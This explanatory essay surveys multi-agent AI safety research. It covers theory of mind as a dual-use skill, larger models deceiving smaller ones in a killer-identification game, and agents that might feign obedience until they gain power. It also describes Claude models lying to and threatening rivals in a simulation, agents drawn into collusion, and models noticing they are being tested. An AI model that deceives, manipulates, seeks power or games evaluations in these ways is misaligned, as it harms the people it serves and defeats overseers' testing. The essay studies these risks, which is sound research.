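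Some researchers hope that AI systems will serve people better if they understand them better. People rarely spell out everything they want. In Anthropic's example, someone who asks an agent to buy new shoes also cares about the size, price and delivery time. Dafoe and colleagues add that people may not even be fully aware of their own preferences, so an agent that only follows explicit instructions will sometimes get things wrong. An agent that misreads people can harm them while trying to help, just as Anthropic's agents fought each other because they mistook conflicting instructions for hostility.

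Other researchers think this overlooks the main danger. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), there was never any doubt that advanced AI would understand human values, and better theory of mind is "dual-use" because manipulation and deception require it too. In the Sally-Anne story, Anne could deliberately fool Sally about the marble only if she understood that Sally can believe something false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same connection and describes an experiment by O'Gara with a game in which players have to identify a killer among them. Larger models deceived smaller ones, and killers played by GPT-4 avoided being identified more often than killers played by smaller models.

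Training by reward strengthens an agent's model of its partner when the model raises the agent's own score, whatever the agent uses it for. In Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen task, the agents that could direct their partner formed the strongest partner models. This did no harm because both cooks got the same reward. But in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players' interests differ, an agent learned to exploit its opponent's readiness to adapt.

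Dafoe and colleagues accept that understanding someone's weaknesses is useful for coercion, but argue that broad improvements in cooperative skill should still do more good than harm. If everyone gets better at coercion and at resisting it, the gains should largely cancel out, just as two chess players who both train gain little advantage over each other. Gains in cooperation, however, add up. They also point to history and evolution, in which large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

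This argument depends on the improvements being widely shared. If an AI system becomes much better at persuading people, those people don't automatically become better at noticing, so nothing may offset its advantage. Dafoe and colleagues recognize that the outcome depends on who gains the skills, and suggest looking for advances that help honest communication more than deception, such as trusted mediators and reputation systems.

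### What does multi-agent training teach agents to want?

How an agent uses its understanding also depends on its goals, and multi-agent training may shape those too. *Multi-agent safety* (Ngo, 2020) considers agents that become intelligent through a long period of cooperating and competing, for example over virtual food, in a simulated world. Gathering resources and building coalitions would be useful there in almost any situation, so the agents might come to pursue them for their own sake.

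Suppose developers then briefly train such an agent to run a company, a job in which it should not hoard resources for itself. The agent might lose its old goal, or it might keep the goal and learn to appear obedient until it has more power. Ngo thinks the agent is more likely to keep the goal, because learning to appear obedient takes only one new inference, while losing the goal requires removing something that training has reinforced for a long time.

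Ngo's remedy is to have people give the agents instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying, and to make these instructions often conflict with the agents' other motives. One commenter objected that agents might still learn to obey only to survive and get resources. Ngo shared this concern but hoped it would matter less if obedience training began perhaps 20% of the way through instead of at the very end.

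Today's language models, by contrast, first learn from an enormous amount of human text and are trained in teams later. By Ngo's reasoning, team training should therefore be less likely to determine an agent's basic goals, though it can still change how the agent behaves. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to other agents.

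Anderson describes Claude models lying to and threatening rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either. This suggests that training for a sensible purpose can produce bad dispositions, and that developers can remove some of them if they find the cause.

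Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that training agents to outdo one another could favor traits such as dishonesty and spite. They cite an experiment in which an agent with partly conflicting interests learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. But they think agents are more likely to become cooperative if they train in situations that reward cooperation, which is perhaps the best reply to Ngo's worry. Agents can also become too cooperative with each other, however. Anderson points out that an agent that readily drops its own task for the group's is easier to draw into collusion, while one that sticks firmly to its task may be harder for people to correct.

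Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, propose measuring theory of mind as part of testing whether a model is safe. A high score would show that a model could serve or deceive people well, but not which it would do. To learn that, testers also need to see how it behaves when it could gain by acting against others. Hammond and colleagues suggest putting agents in such situations and making it seem that nobody is watching. These tests are informative only if the agent doesn't realize it's being tested. Perrault and Wilder found that GLM 5.3, a model whose full reasoning they could read, mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19% of its responses in their ordinary setting. An agent with a good model of people may also be good at guessing what its testers hope to see.
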